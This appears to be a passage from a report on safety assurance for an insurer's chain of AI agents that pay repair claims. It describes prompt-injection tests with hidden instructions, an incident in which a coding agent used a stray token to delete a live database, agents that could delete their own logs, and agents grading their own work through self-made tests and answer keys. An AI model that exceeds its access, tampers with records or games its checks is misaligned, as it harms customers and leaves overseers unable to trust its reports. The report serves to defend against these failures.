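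In joint testing, the platform's agreement obliges every participant to bring its agent to a shared test environment, and all participants see the results. The test runs the real agents together, so it can reveal misunderstandings such as the two meanings of "authorised". The results can support a failure rate for named versions of the agents under the tested conditions, but no longer do so once a firm changes its agent or a new firm joins. A firm might also bring a version that behaves better than the one it uses for business. Researchers are still developing shared test environments, so the insurer's platform may not have one.

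Otherwise, the insurer can build its own stand-ins for the repair firms. Reid and colleagues mention using copies of one's own agent, which takes little work, but copies share the same habits and vocabulary and so will rarely misunderstand each other. A better set would include a careless firm that omits the tax, a firm that inflates its quotes and a firm that hides instructions in the description of the work. Such tests can show how the insurer's agents respond to each behaviour. They can't give a failure rate for the platform, because the insurer doesn't know how often real firms behave in these ways.

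The 2026 report makes a related distinction between what an agent can do (capability) and what it tends to do in real conditions (propensity). Joint tests give some evidence about propensity. If the insurer tests with stand-ins instead, it has to plan for anything a repair firm's agent might be capable of.

| Method | What the insurer can claim | What would undermine the claim |
|---|---|---|
| Joint testing | These versions of the agents together produce wrong payments at no more than a stated rate | A firm changes its agent, or its agent behaved better in the test than in business |
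| Simulated counterparties | The insurer's agents respond correctly to a stated range of behaviour | A real agent behaves in a way outside that range |

The insurer can combine the two by recording the messages from a joint test and using them to make its stand-ins more realistic. It can then repeat the tests whenever its own agents change, without asking the repair firms to take part each time.

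### Ordinary runs for the insurer's three agents

The insurer needs ordinary runs to estimate how often its own chain pays wrongly, and planted faults to learn what happens when a specific fault occurs. For the ordinary runs, it feeds past insurance claims through the complete chain, with a dummy gateway in place of the bank. By the 3/n rule, 15,000 runs with no unauthorised payment due to faults between agents would support the limit of 2 in 10,000. The same runs test the limit of 10 in 10,000 for all causes.

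The insurer should decide before testing which results would count for and against each claim. At 95% confidence for each threshold, and if the runs are independent, the numbers of unauthorised payments in 15,000 runs are as follows.

| Result | All causes (limit 10 in 10,000) | Faults between agents (limit 2 in 10,000) |
|---|---|---|
| Supports the claim | 0 to 8 | 0 |
| Settles nothing | 9 to 22 | 1 to 6 |
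| Refutes the claim | 23 or more | 7 or more |

A system exactly at the overall limit would average 15 unauthorised payments per test, with 8 or fewer in about 4% of tests and 23 or more in about 3%.

If the result falls in the middle row, the insurer has to either fix the cause and start a new test with different insurance claims, or make a weaker claim in its assurance case. It also needs a rule for assigning causes. A sensible rule is to attribute an unauthorised payment to a fault between agents if every agent kept to its contract.

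To score the runs, the insurer can compare each decision with the one an employee made at the time. Where they differ, an auditor decides which decision was right. Auditors should also recheck a random sample of the cases where both approved the payment, because the system and the employee may have made the same mistake.

### Planted faults for the insurer's three agents

The insurer then plants six faults, each in 150 insurance claims chosen so that the fault would cause an unauthorised payment if nothing stopped it.

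| Where | Planted fault | Required response |
|---|---|---|
| Intake file | The line about a warranty disappears before the software signs the file | A check against the original document blocks the approval |
| Approval record | The claims department withdraws the approval just before payment | The system pays nothing |
| Payment gateway | The confirmation gets lost, and the payment agent sends the instruction again | The gateway pays once |
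| Claims folder | A false price list appears under a plausible name | No payment changes |
| Policy database | Two lookups disagree about whether the policy is active | The insurance claim goes to an employee |
| Routing | One customer's file arrives under another customer's insurance claim | The assessment agent's software rejects the file |

The insurer runs each faulted case three times, each time with a matching clean run, for 5,400 runs in total. The fault has escaped in a case if any of the three faulted runs ends in an unauthorised payment.

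If a fault occurs at rate q in normal use and escapes at rate e, it causes unauthorised payments at rate q × e. Suppose the insurer's records show that each of the six faults affects at most 1 insurance claim in 1,000. If a fault never escapes in its 150 cases, its escape rate is at most about 3.2%. This bound is higher than 3/n so that all six bounds hold together with 95% confidence. Each fault then causes at most 0.32 unauthorised payments per 10,000 insurance claims, and the six together cause at most 1.9, just inside the limit of 2.

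This calculation needs only 900 insurance claims instead of 15,000, but it covers only the faults on the insurer's list. The ordinary runs can reveal others, so the insurer needs both. A new system has no records of how often each fault occurs, so the insurer may have to guess cautiously until it has run a pilot.

A single counterexample is enough to refute some claims, even if the overall rate of wrong payments stays low. Two examples are the insurer's claims that the gateway pays each approval only once and that an error in one file affects no payment on any other insurance claim.

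A long run can also check whether errors spread between insurance claims. The insurer could feed a month's work, about 8,300 insurance claims, through the chain without clearing the claims folder, then repeat the month once in the same order and once in a different order. Some payments will change even in the same order because language models' outputs vary from run to run. If more payments change in the different order, earlier insurance claims are probably influencing later ones.

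### Why the runs may not be independent

Repeated cases weaken the ordinary runs just as repeated layouts weaken supplier A's trials. Suppose the insurer has only 500 suitable past insurance claims and runs each of them 30 times. Statisticians estimate the equivalent number of independent runs as

n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

Here n is the total number of runs, m is the number of repeats per case, and ρ is the correlation between repeats of the same case. With ρ = 0.2, the 15,000 runs give about as much information as 2,200 independent runs. Even with no failures, the upper bound on the failure rate would be about 14 in 10,000, seven times the limit for faults between agents. Zhou and colleagues accounted for this correlation by resampling whole tasks, not single runs, when they calculated their margins of error.

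The insurer receives 100,000 claims a year, so it can avoid most repeats by running 15,000 different claims once each. But all 15,000 runs would still use the same version of the model. If that version tends to ignore crossed-out totals, it will do so wherever they appear. This weakness will affect the test results only as often as crossed-out totals occur in the sample.

A shared set of scenarios causes a similar problem. If the past insurance claims come from a year without hail, the runs won't show how the chain handles 2,000 damaged roofs in one week, however many times the insurer repeats them. If the insurer uses a language model to write the missing scenarios, it may get only situations that language models readily produce, and its own agents may handle exactly those well.

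### The gap between the test and real use

However many runs the insurer completes, it must still infer from a test environment how the system will behave in a live business. Richard, Frase and colleagues (2026), in *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control*, consider this inference the weakest part of an assurance case for AI agents. A test supports a claim about the system in use only if the tested version, the conditions, the sampled cases and the measurements all correspond to real use. Agents choose their own sources and tools, and may carry memories from one task to the next, so the system in use can become different from the one the testers saw.

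After reviewing 240 testing practices, Richard and colleagues conclude that the evidence does not support broad claims about how such systems behave. They think narrower claims are possible if the methods mature, such as claims about a bounded set of tasks or about limits that software enforces during operation. The insurer's system is far simpler than a military command network, since its agents run in a fixed order and have few tools, and its top claim is already limited to a specific release and type of document. The objection is therefore weaker here, but it still applies when storms occur, new kinds of invoice appear or fraudsters change their methods.

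Reid and colleagues suggest building in a margin by multiplying the failure rate from a simulation by a safety factor, with a larger factor for less trustworthy simulations. That factor is hard to choose. In the swarm experiment, the time in forbidden or restricted zones grew by a factor of 1.6 on one measure and 4 on another between the detailed simulator and the real robots. If the insurer chose 4, it would need about 12,000 test runs without a failure to show a rate of 1 in 4,000 and so claim 1 in 1,000 in use, and it would still have no good evidence that 4 was enough.

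A limited release gives better evidence because it involves real customers. The insurer could start with a random tenth of its insurance claims for repairs of up to $500. If all its insurance claims were that small, the pilot would handle about 190 a week and take roughly 16 weeks to reach 3,000. Even if the system paid wrongly twenty times as often as the limit allows, it would make about 60 wrong payments in that period and lose at most $30,000. Auditors who checked every payment would probably find the first wrong one within days and could stop the pilot much sooner.

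The pilot's results can also be misleading. Reid and colleagues warn that the extra human oversight may hide coordination faults that appear once people step back. If an employee checks every payment before it goes out, the insurer should record the system's decision before the employee sees it, and count every wrong decision, including those the employee catches. The insurer then has to remove the employee's check while the payments are still small, because the system it plans to run won't have that check.

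How far the earlier results still apply also depends on how the insurer expands the release. If it chose the tenth of small insurance claims used in the pilot at random, expanding to half of them changes little except the volume, and most of the evidence still holds. Raising the cap from $500 to $5,000 brings in different repairs, longer invoices and customers with more to gain from fraud. A forger who would not study the system for $500 might do so for $5,000, so the insurer needs fresh fraud tests and another limited release before it raises the cap.

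## Reviewing the case and keeping it valid after changes

After the pilot, someone who didn't help build or test the system has to judge whether the evidence justifies letting it pay customers automatically. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Cases*, distinguish this job from the developers'. Developers must build a safe system and give compelling reasons to believe it is safe, and reviewers check that they have done so. Reviewers may order independent analyses, which can lead to a revision, but they don't reconstruct the case.

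### From the claim to the evidence

The reviewer starts by comparing the insurer's top claim with what happens in the claims department. The top claim covers typed English documents that policyholders submit through the portal, but staff may since have begun scanning and uploading letters for customers who can't use it. The written case won't mention this, so the reviewer needs to visit the department and pull recent files. If 5% of uploads were scanned letters, a random sample of 100 would almost certainly include at least one.

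Next, the reviewer should trace each assumption to the party that guarantees it. The insurer has a list with one name beside each assumption, but a named person may have left or never done the check. The reviewer should ask for the date and result of the latest check, and compare the wording of the assumption with that of the guarantee. Supplier A might write "legible" and mean pages scanned at a certain resolution, while the portal accepts any file that opens.

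The reviewer then looks for evidence that has been counted twice. If the insurer gave suppliers A and B the same 500 past invoices and later used those invoices in its own trials, it would be citing three reports based on one sample.

Bloomfield and Rushby give a formula for how much a second piece of evidence adds. If C is the claim, E₁ the evidence already in hand and E₂ the new evidence, then

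P(C given E₁ and E₂) / P(C given E₁) = P(E₂ given C and E₁) / P(E₂ given E₁)

New evidence raises confidence most when it would be unlikely if the claim were false. Suppose one set of tests has left the reviewer 80% confident that the fraud check meets its target. The check might pass a second set made in the same way 99% of the time if it meets the target and 95% of the time if it doesn't, so another pass would raise confidence only to 81%. A different kind of test, such as phoning repair firms about a sample of approved invoices, might come out clean 95% of the time if the check meets the target and 30% of the time if it doesn't. A clean result would then raise confidence from 80% to 93%.

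Good evidence can also be used to answer the wrong question. During the Second World War, the US Army Air Force counted bullet holes in returning planes and found 1.73 per square foot in the fuselage but only 1.11 in the engine. The statistician Abraham Wald advised putting more armour where there were fewer holes, because the count covered only planes that had survived and so showed where a plane could be hit and still fly home. The insurer's audits have a similar gap, because they cover only the insurance claims that the system paid and can't show whether it wrongly rejected others.

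### Defeaters and Assurance 2.0

The reviewer's next task is to search for defeaters, which are specific reasons to doubt a claim, an inference or a piece of evidence. Bloomfield and Rushby's method, Assurance 2.0, gives rules for this search.

In Assurance 2.0, every step of the argument must be deductive, meaning the parent claim must be true if the sub-claims are. The insurer's overall limit of 10 unauthorised payments per 10,000 insurance claims follows from the limits for the separate causes only if there are no other causes. The insurer must state this condition as a "side-claim", which a reviewer can challenge directly. Bloomfield and Rushby argue that if the sub-claims merely suggest the conclusion, the step is either mistaken or missing a sub-claim.

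Anyone can attach a defeater to any part of the argument. The affected claim then counts as unsupported until somebody has investigated.

| Outcome | Example | What the insurer does |
|---|---|---|
| Refuted | "The model saw the test invoices in training." They were private documents that nobody had published. | Restores the claim and keeps the exchange on file for later reviewers |
| Sustained | "The auditors saw the agent's decision before making their own." They did. | Repeats the audit with the decisions hidden |
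| Accepted as a residual doubt | "Two of the 15,000 test logs lack a time." This is true but makes no difference. | Records the doubt and the reason for accepting it |

A claim with a sustained defeater is unsupported, but it may still be true. The agents may well have performed as the auditors reported, though the insurer can no longer use that audit to show it.

A refutation can itself be challenged. If supplier A once posted 30 of the invoices on a public support forum, the argument that they were private fails. *Defeaters and Eliminative Argumentation in Assurance 2.0* (Bloomfield, Netkachova and Rushby, 2024) explains how to handle several levels of defeaters. It also covers an opposite approach, eliminative argumentation, which means trying to refute every reason why the top claim could be false. This keeps attention on doubts, but it depends on a complete list of reasons. An insurer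 that overlooked a cause of wrong payments would probably overlook it under either approach.

The reviewer can stop when the argument is "indefeasible", meaning the reviewer is confident that no remaining doubt would change the decision. A reviewer who knows little about fraud might become confident too early. The insurer's fraud investigators and experienced claims handlers know how payments go wrong, so the reviewer should ask them for defeaters too. Bloomfield and Rushby acknowledge that raising and managing defeaters in practice needs further evaluation.

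### The dispute over numerical confidence

Ending a review with a single calculated figure, such as 92% confidence in the top claim, would be convenient, but the figure may not be reliable. In *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments*, NASA researchers Graydon and Holloway (2016) examined 12 methods for calculating one. They could get implausible results from every method by altering the inventors' own examples. They also noted that inventors usually offered an example with a plausible answer instead of a controlled experiment or a historical study.

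Bloomfield and Rushby's earlier method had a similar weakness. It multiplied together the confidence in every piece of evidence and every assumption. Twenty items at 99% each give 82%, but deleting five of them raises the result to 86%, even though the argument now has less support. Bloomfield and Rushby (2025), in *Quantifying Confidence in Assurance 2.0 Arguments*, no longer recommend this method for general use. Their new method takes account of why the sub-claims support the parent claim. For example, two different checks of the same property can raise confidence, while sub-claims about separate circumstances need another formula. They show that Graydon and Holloway's counterexamples don't affect the new method, which is useful but doesn't show that its figures predict which systems will fail.

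There are historical examples for and against expressing confidence as a number. Before the Bay of Pigs invasion, decision-makers interpreted the phrase "fair chance" differently, and a number might have exposed the disagreement. Before the Challenger disaster, managers relied on numerical risk estimates although engineers had serious concerns about the shuttle's O-ring seals in cold weather. Bloomfield and Rushby would calculate confidence only after the argument has passed the logical review and the search for defeaters.

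The dispute does not affect the insurer's failure rates, because unauthorised payments are events that auditors can count. The insurer can still add up its suppliers' limits, even though adding up doubts is generally a poor way to measure confidence in an argument. A rough confidence figure may help the reviewer choose which test to order next, but whether the insurer can deploy the system shouldn't depend on it.

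### Deciding whether the remaining doubt is acceptable

The reviewer ends with a written judgement of whether the system is adequately safe, based on the case and other relevant documents. NCC Group (2024), a security company, calls this a "sentencing statement". The insurer's claims director then decides whether to accept the remaining risk.

That decision requires a list of what remains unknown. *Accountable partial understanding* (Dykstra, 2026) proposes a register of residual unknowns, in which each entry relates to a specific claim, has an owner and can trigger a response. Entries may expire, because an unknown that is tolerable during an emergency may be unacceptable in long-term use.

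The insurer's register might record that no test covered a hailstorm. Suppose a storm brings 2,000 claims. If wrong payments rose to ten times the permitted rate, there would be 20, which could fit within the yearly allowance of 100. At a hundred times the rate, there would be 200, which would exceed it. The reviewer has no evidence of which rate is more likely, so the insurer shouldn't simply accept the doubt. It could instead suspend automatic payment whenever roof claims exceed a set number in a day.

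### Evidence that a supplier keeps confidential

Supplier B may refuse to show the insurer its prompts and test files. Assurance 2.0 allows for this because reviewers can assess part of a case separately and then use only its top claim in the main argument, though someone still has to assess the hidden part.

| What the supplier provides | What the reviewer learns | What the reviewer still doesn't know |
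|---|---|---|
| A summary of its tests | The number of trials, the conditions and the results | Whether the supplier left out worse results |
| A signed attestation | Who takes responsibility for the guarantee | Whether that person is right |
| A report by an independent assessor who saw the evidence | Whether an outsider thinks the evidence supports the guarantee | The answer to any question outside the assessor's scope |
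| Access to the agent for the insurer's own tests | How often the agent fails on the insurer's files | Why it fails, and what the supplier plans to change |

Selective reporting can make a summary misleading even when every statement in it is true. An agent exactly at its permitted error rate has about a 5% chance of completing supplier B's 10,000 trials without an error. If supplier B runs ten such tests and reports only the best, the chance that it can report an error-free test rises to about 40%. The reviewer should ask how many tests the supplier ran, including abandoned ones, and have the attestation cover that number.

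Buyers of complex security products have long relied on outside evaluation, under schemes such as the Common Criteria, because no buyer can understand such a product alone. But an assessor who knows software security may not understand plumbers' invoices. The insurer can partly make up for this by giving the assessor its own list of defeaters and asking it to mark each one as refuted, sustained or not examined. It could also give the assessor 1,000 files with known answers to run on supplier B's premises. This would let the insurer control the questions without seeing supplier B's prompts. If supplier B refuses all of this, the reviewer should treat its guarantee as an unsupported claim.

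### When the provider updates the model

Suppose the provider withdraws the model version that the intake and assessment agents use, and both suppliers move to its successor. *Facilitating the Maintenance of Safety Cases*, by Jaradat, Bate and Punnekkat, explains that evidence is valid only in the context in which engineers obtained it. After a change, the evidence may describe the old product or rest on outdated assumptions. *Towards Trustworthy Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a survey on robots and other physical AI systems, also warns against assuming that evidence is still valid after a material change.

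Jaradat and colleagues propose attaching a manifest to each piece of evidence, listing everything that went into it and the version of each item. If an item in use now has a higher version number than the one in the manifest, a program flags the evidence as out of date. For supplier A's accuracy test, the manifest might be:

{(model, 3), (prompt, 12), (test documents, 5)}

When the model moves to version 4, the program flags the test. The search should also cover indirect inputs. For example, supplier B tested its agent on files that supplier A's agent had written, so its results would depend on the old model even if only supplier A had changed versions. The program finds suspect evidence, but an expert has to decide whether that evidence still supports the claim. The program will also miss any input that nobody listed.

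In the insurer's case, suppose the payment agent and the fraud check use other models, and the fraud check reads the original documents. The table shows which modules stand (still support their claims) and which lapse (no longer support them).

| Module | After the update | What to do or rerun |
|---|---|---|
| The model's properties and limits | Lapses | The provider documents the new version; the suppliers check that it permits their use |
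| Intake agent | Test results lapse; the argument that the test plan covers every field stands | 10,000 clean trials; attacks with hidden instructions |
| Assessment agent | Test results lapse; the argument for the test plan stands | 10,000 clean trials on files from the new intake agent |
| Link from intake to assessment | Lapses, because the new model may use a field that the old one ignored | Change one field at a time and see which changes affect the decision |
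| Check of each file against the original document | Lapses, because the insurer measured it on the old model's mistakes | Run it on files that the new model gets wrong |
| Fraud check | Stands | Nothing |
| Payment agent and gateway | Stands | Only a check that new approval records have the right format |
| Combined capabilities | The list of permissions stands; the rules need review | Recalculate what the agents can do together; try again to make them connect to unapproved services |
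| Faults between agents | Lapses | 15,000 ordinary runs; four of the six planted faults |
| Top claim | Unsupported | Complete the work above; repeat the limited release |

The insurer can skip two of the planted faults, the withdrawn approval and the lost confirmation, because they involve only the payment agent and the gateway. The other four need 3,600 runs, so the large tests total 38,600. The insurer avoids repeating the 30,000 trials of the payment agent. Supplier A has to finish before supplier B can test on realistic files, and the trials of the full chain come last, so the provider's notice period has to cover the whole sequence.

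A much shorter comparison can reveal a bad update, but it doesn't justify counting the old model's record as evidence for the new one. The suppliers may want a short test because they believe the new model is better. But even if the new intake agent makes no errors on 1,000 documents, the upper bound on its error rate is still 30 in 10,000, ten times its limit.

Contracts limit how far a change spreads. If supplier A can still guarantee at most 3 faulty files in 10,000 with its new model, the error budget doesn't need to change. If the limit rises to 4, the insurer must make up the difference elsewhere. In *Contracts-based Maintenance of Safety Cases*, Jaradat (2018) studied how contracts can identify which parts a change affects and which it doesn't, and described the preliminary results as promising. The process that Jaradat and colleagues build on starts by listing likely changes so that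 engineers can draw module boundaries around them, and the insurer should list a new model release first.

### Monitoring assumptions in service

Some changes happen without notice. Jaradat's thesis proposes taking thresholds from the contracts and comparing them continuously with operational data. The insurer could do this with its overall limit, but the results would come slowly. If auditors check 300 random payments a week and the rate of wrong payments jumps from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 100, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one wrong payment in the first week. If the rate only doubles, they would need roughly half a year to detect the increase reliably.

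The insurer can often get an earlier warning by monitoring the assumptions behind the limit. Supplier A's contract allows roughly 58 of about 1,900 insurance claims a week to go to an employee because the agent can't process the documents. If a new group of customers starts sending handwritten invoices and the number sent to employees doubles, the insurer will see it within a week. It can also monitor the average length of invoices, the share from unfamiliar repair firms and the model version in each reply.

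Dykstra recommends testing the monitoring itself. An auditor secretly introduces a change, such as an altered prompt or a new tool permission, and measures how long anyone takes to recognise that earlier evidence no longer applies. He calls this delay the "invalidation latency". The insurer handles about 270 insurance claims a day, so a two-day delay would leave about 550 handled without a valid assurance case.

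### Tracing an incident across organisations

To trace how a wrong payment happened, the insurer has to combine records from several companies. It can do this only if every record about an insurance claim carries the same reference number. The handover log that Srinivasan proposes would also need the time, the agent's version, the authority for the action, and hashes of what the agent received and sent. A hash is a short code calculated from a file, and in practice it changes whenever the file does. If the hash of supplier A's output matches the hash of supplier B's input, the file did not change on the way. The suppliers can check this without showing anyone the contents, which they release only for a disputed case.

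Software outside the agents should write these records, because an agent that controls its own log could delete evidence against it. Even a complete log may be hard to read. Reid and colleagues warn that communication between agents could drift beyond what people can understand, which is a reason to keep handovers in fixed fields.

Identifying the agent that caused a loss is often easy, but it doesn't establish which company should have prevented it. *Rogue AI Is Becoming a Corporate Alibi* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary, describes an incident at PocketOS, a small company that makes software for car rental businesses. In April 2026, a Cursor coding agent running Claude Opus 4.6 hit a credential problem while working in a staging (testing) environment. It found an access token in an unrelated file and used it to delete a storage volume containing the live database. Somebody had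 left the token where the agent could find it, and the token allowed deletions.

Investigators can separate the contributions by replaying the incident and changing one thing at a time. Suppose a policy covers sudden leaks but not slow ones. The invoice says "slow leak", the intake agent records "leak", and the assessment agent approves the claim. Supplier A's guarantee doesn't cover the cause of the damage, and the insurer never closed that gap. In 20 replays of the original file, the assessment agent approves the claim 16 times. With "slow" restored, it approves once. With the original file but an instruction to refer unclear causes to an employee, it approves twice. Either change would usually have prevented the payment, so no single step was decisive.

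The insurer is accountable here because it agreed before the incident to own the limit for faults between agents, so nobody has to calculate each agent's share of the blame. The law may not settle who is accountable, since *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds essential gaps in liability, especially for model developers. Replaying the incident also requires the old model, so the provider should keep withdrawn versions available to investigators.

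Harm can occur even when every payment follows the rules. Suppose the insurer accepts any invoice within 5% of the average recent price, and a program updates that average every week from the invoices the insurer has paid. If repair firms always charge slightly above the average and it rises by 1% a week, it will be 68% higher after a year. The insurer can detect the increase only by comparing its prices with an outside index, and the owner of the price list is accountable for doing so.

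An accountable person must also have the power to act. Dykstra uses the term "liability sink" for a person who is formally part of the process and is held responsible, but can't understand or challenge what the system does. An example is an employee who has ten seconds to approve a payment based on a generated summary.

### Does safety engineering fit capable agents?

All these procedures assume that the insurer knows where its system ends. In *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem*, Long (2026), a PhD student in York's safety assurance community, questions whether safety engineering methods work for advanced AI. He argues that applying the usual steps, such as drawing a boundary and specifying the intended use, to a highly capable AI system immediately raises unsolved scientific problems that researchers study as agent foundations.

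The PocketOS incident shows why the boundary is a problem. A diagram of the staging environment would probably have left out the live database, but the agent reached it with a token it found along the way. A more capable agent may find more such routes, including ones its designers could not have listed. Intended use is also too narrow for the insurer, because fraudsters will submit documents designed to mislead its agents.

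The insurer doesn't have to take the boundary for granted. It can treat the whole boundary as a claim to be tested, as it does the list of approved services, with permissions outside the model to enforce it and hired testers trying to break it. A safety case also only has to cover deployment "in a given context" (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, 2026), not every possible use. The insurer has a much smaller context to defend for an agent that reads invoices and can write one file than for a general assistant with internet access.

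The objection about predictability depends on how rare failures must be. Bloomfield and Rushby require "near-complete understanding" of how a system works, and nobody has that for a large language model. Aircraft engineers need it because their target is about one catastrophic failure in a billion hours, and testing a single system for that long would take about 115,000 years. They reach the target by combining tests with strong prior confidence in the design. The insurer needs at most 1 wrong payment in 1,000, which it can test directly as long as future insurance claims resemble the tested ones.

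Long's objection is therefore much stronger against a claim that a highly capable agent will never cause a catastrophe than against the insurer's claim. It will become stronger against the insurer's claim too if each new model is better at getting round restrictions. If last year's model failed to break out, that is only weak evidence that this year's model will fail, so the insurer has to repeat those attacks after every update.

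### Agents that help to produce the evidence

Dykstra raises a different objection, that traditional assurance cases assume the product and the evidence are fairly stable and that people manage changes. AI agents undermine all three assumptions when they write code, generate tests, summarise the results and explain their own actions. His example is a coding agent that writes a security patch and then the tests for it. The tests pass, but they may only confirm that the patch does what the agent meant it to do.

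The insurer could run into this with its test answers. Suppose supplier A uses the same model to read the test invoices and create the answer key of invoice totals. The intake agent misreads 10 invoices in 10,000, but the answer key has the same mistake on 8 of those. The test then shows only 2 errors in 10,000, and the agent appears to meet its limit of 3.

Dykstra's main remedy is to separate the agent from the evidence about it. Supplier A could take the correct totals from the repair firms' own accounts. Someone other than the agent and its developers should control the scoring rules, the logs and the register of unknowns, and an independent team should try to prove the results wrong. A second model is not enough if it has the same prompts, tools and data. Dykstra accepts that the separation can't be perfect, and asks for more of it when the agent can do more harm.

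He still counts assurance cases among the most important tools for the problem, provided that their authors update them as the system changes. He has not tested his proposed framework in practice, and he lists how to measure its success as an open question. Even so, the objection matters in practice for anyone who uses AI to help with a review. If an AI tool suggests 50 defeaters, reviewers can investigate each one, but if it reports that it found none, they have only that report to rely on.
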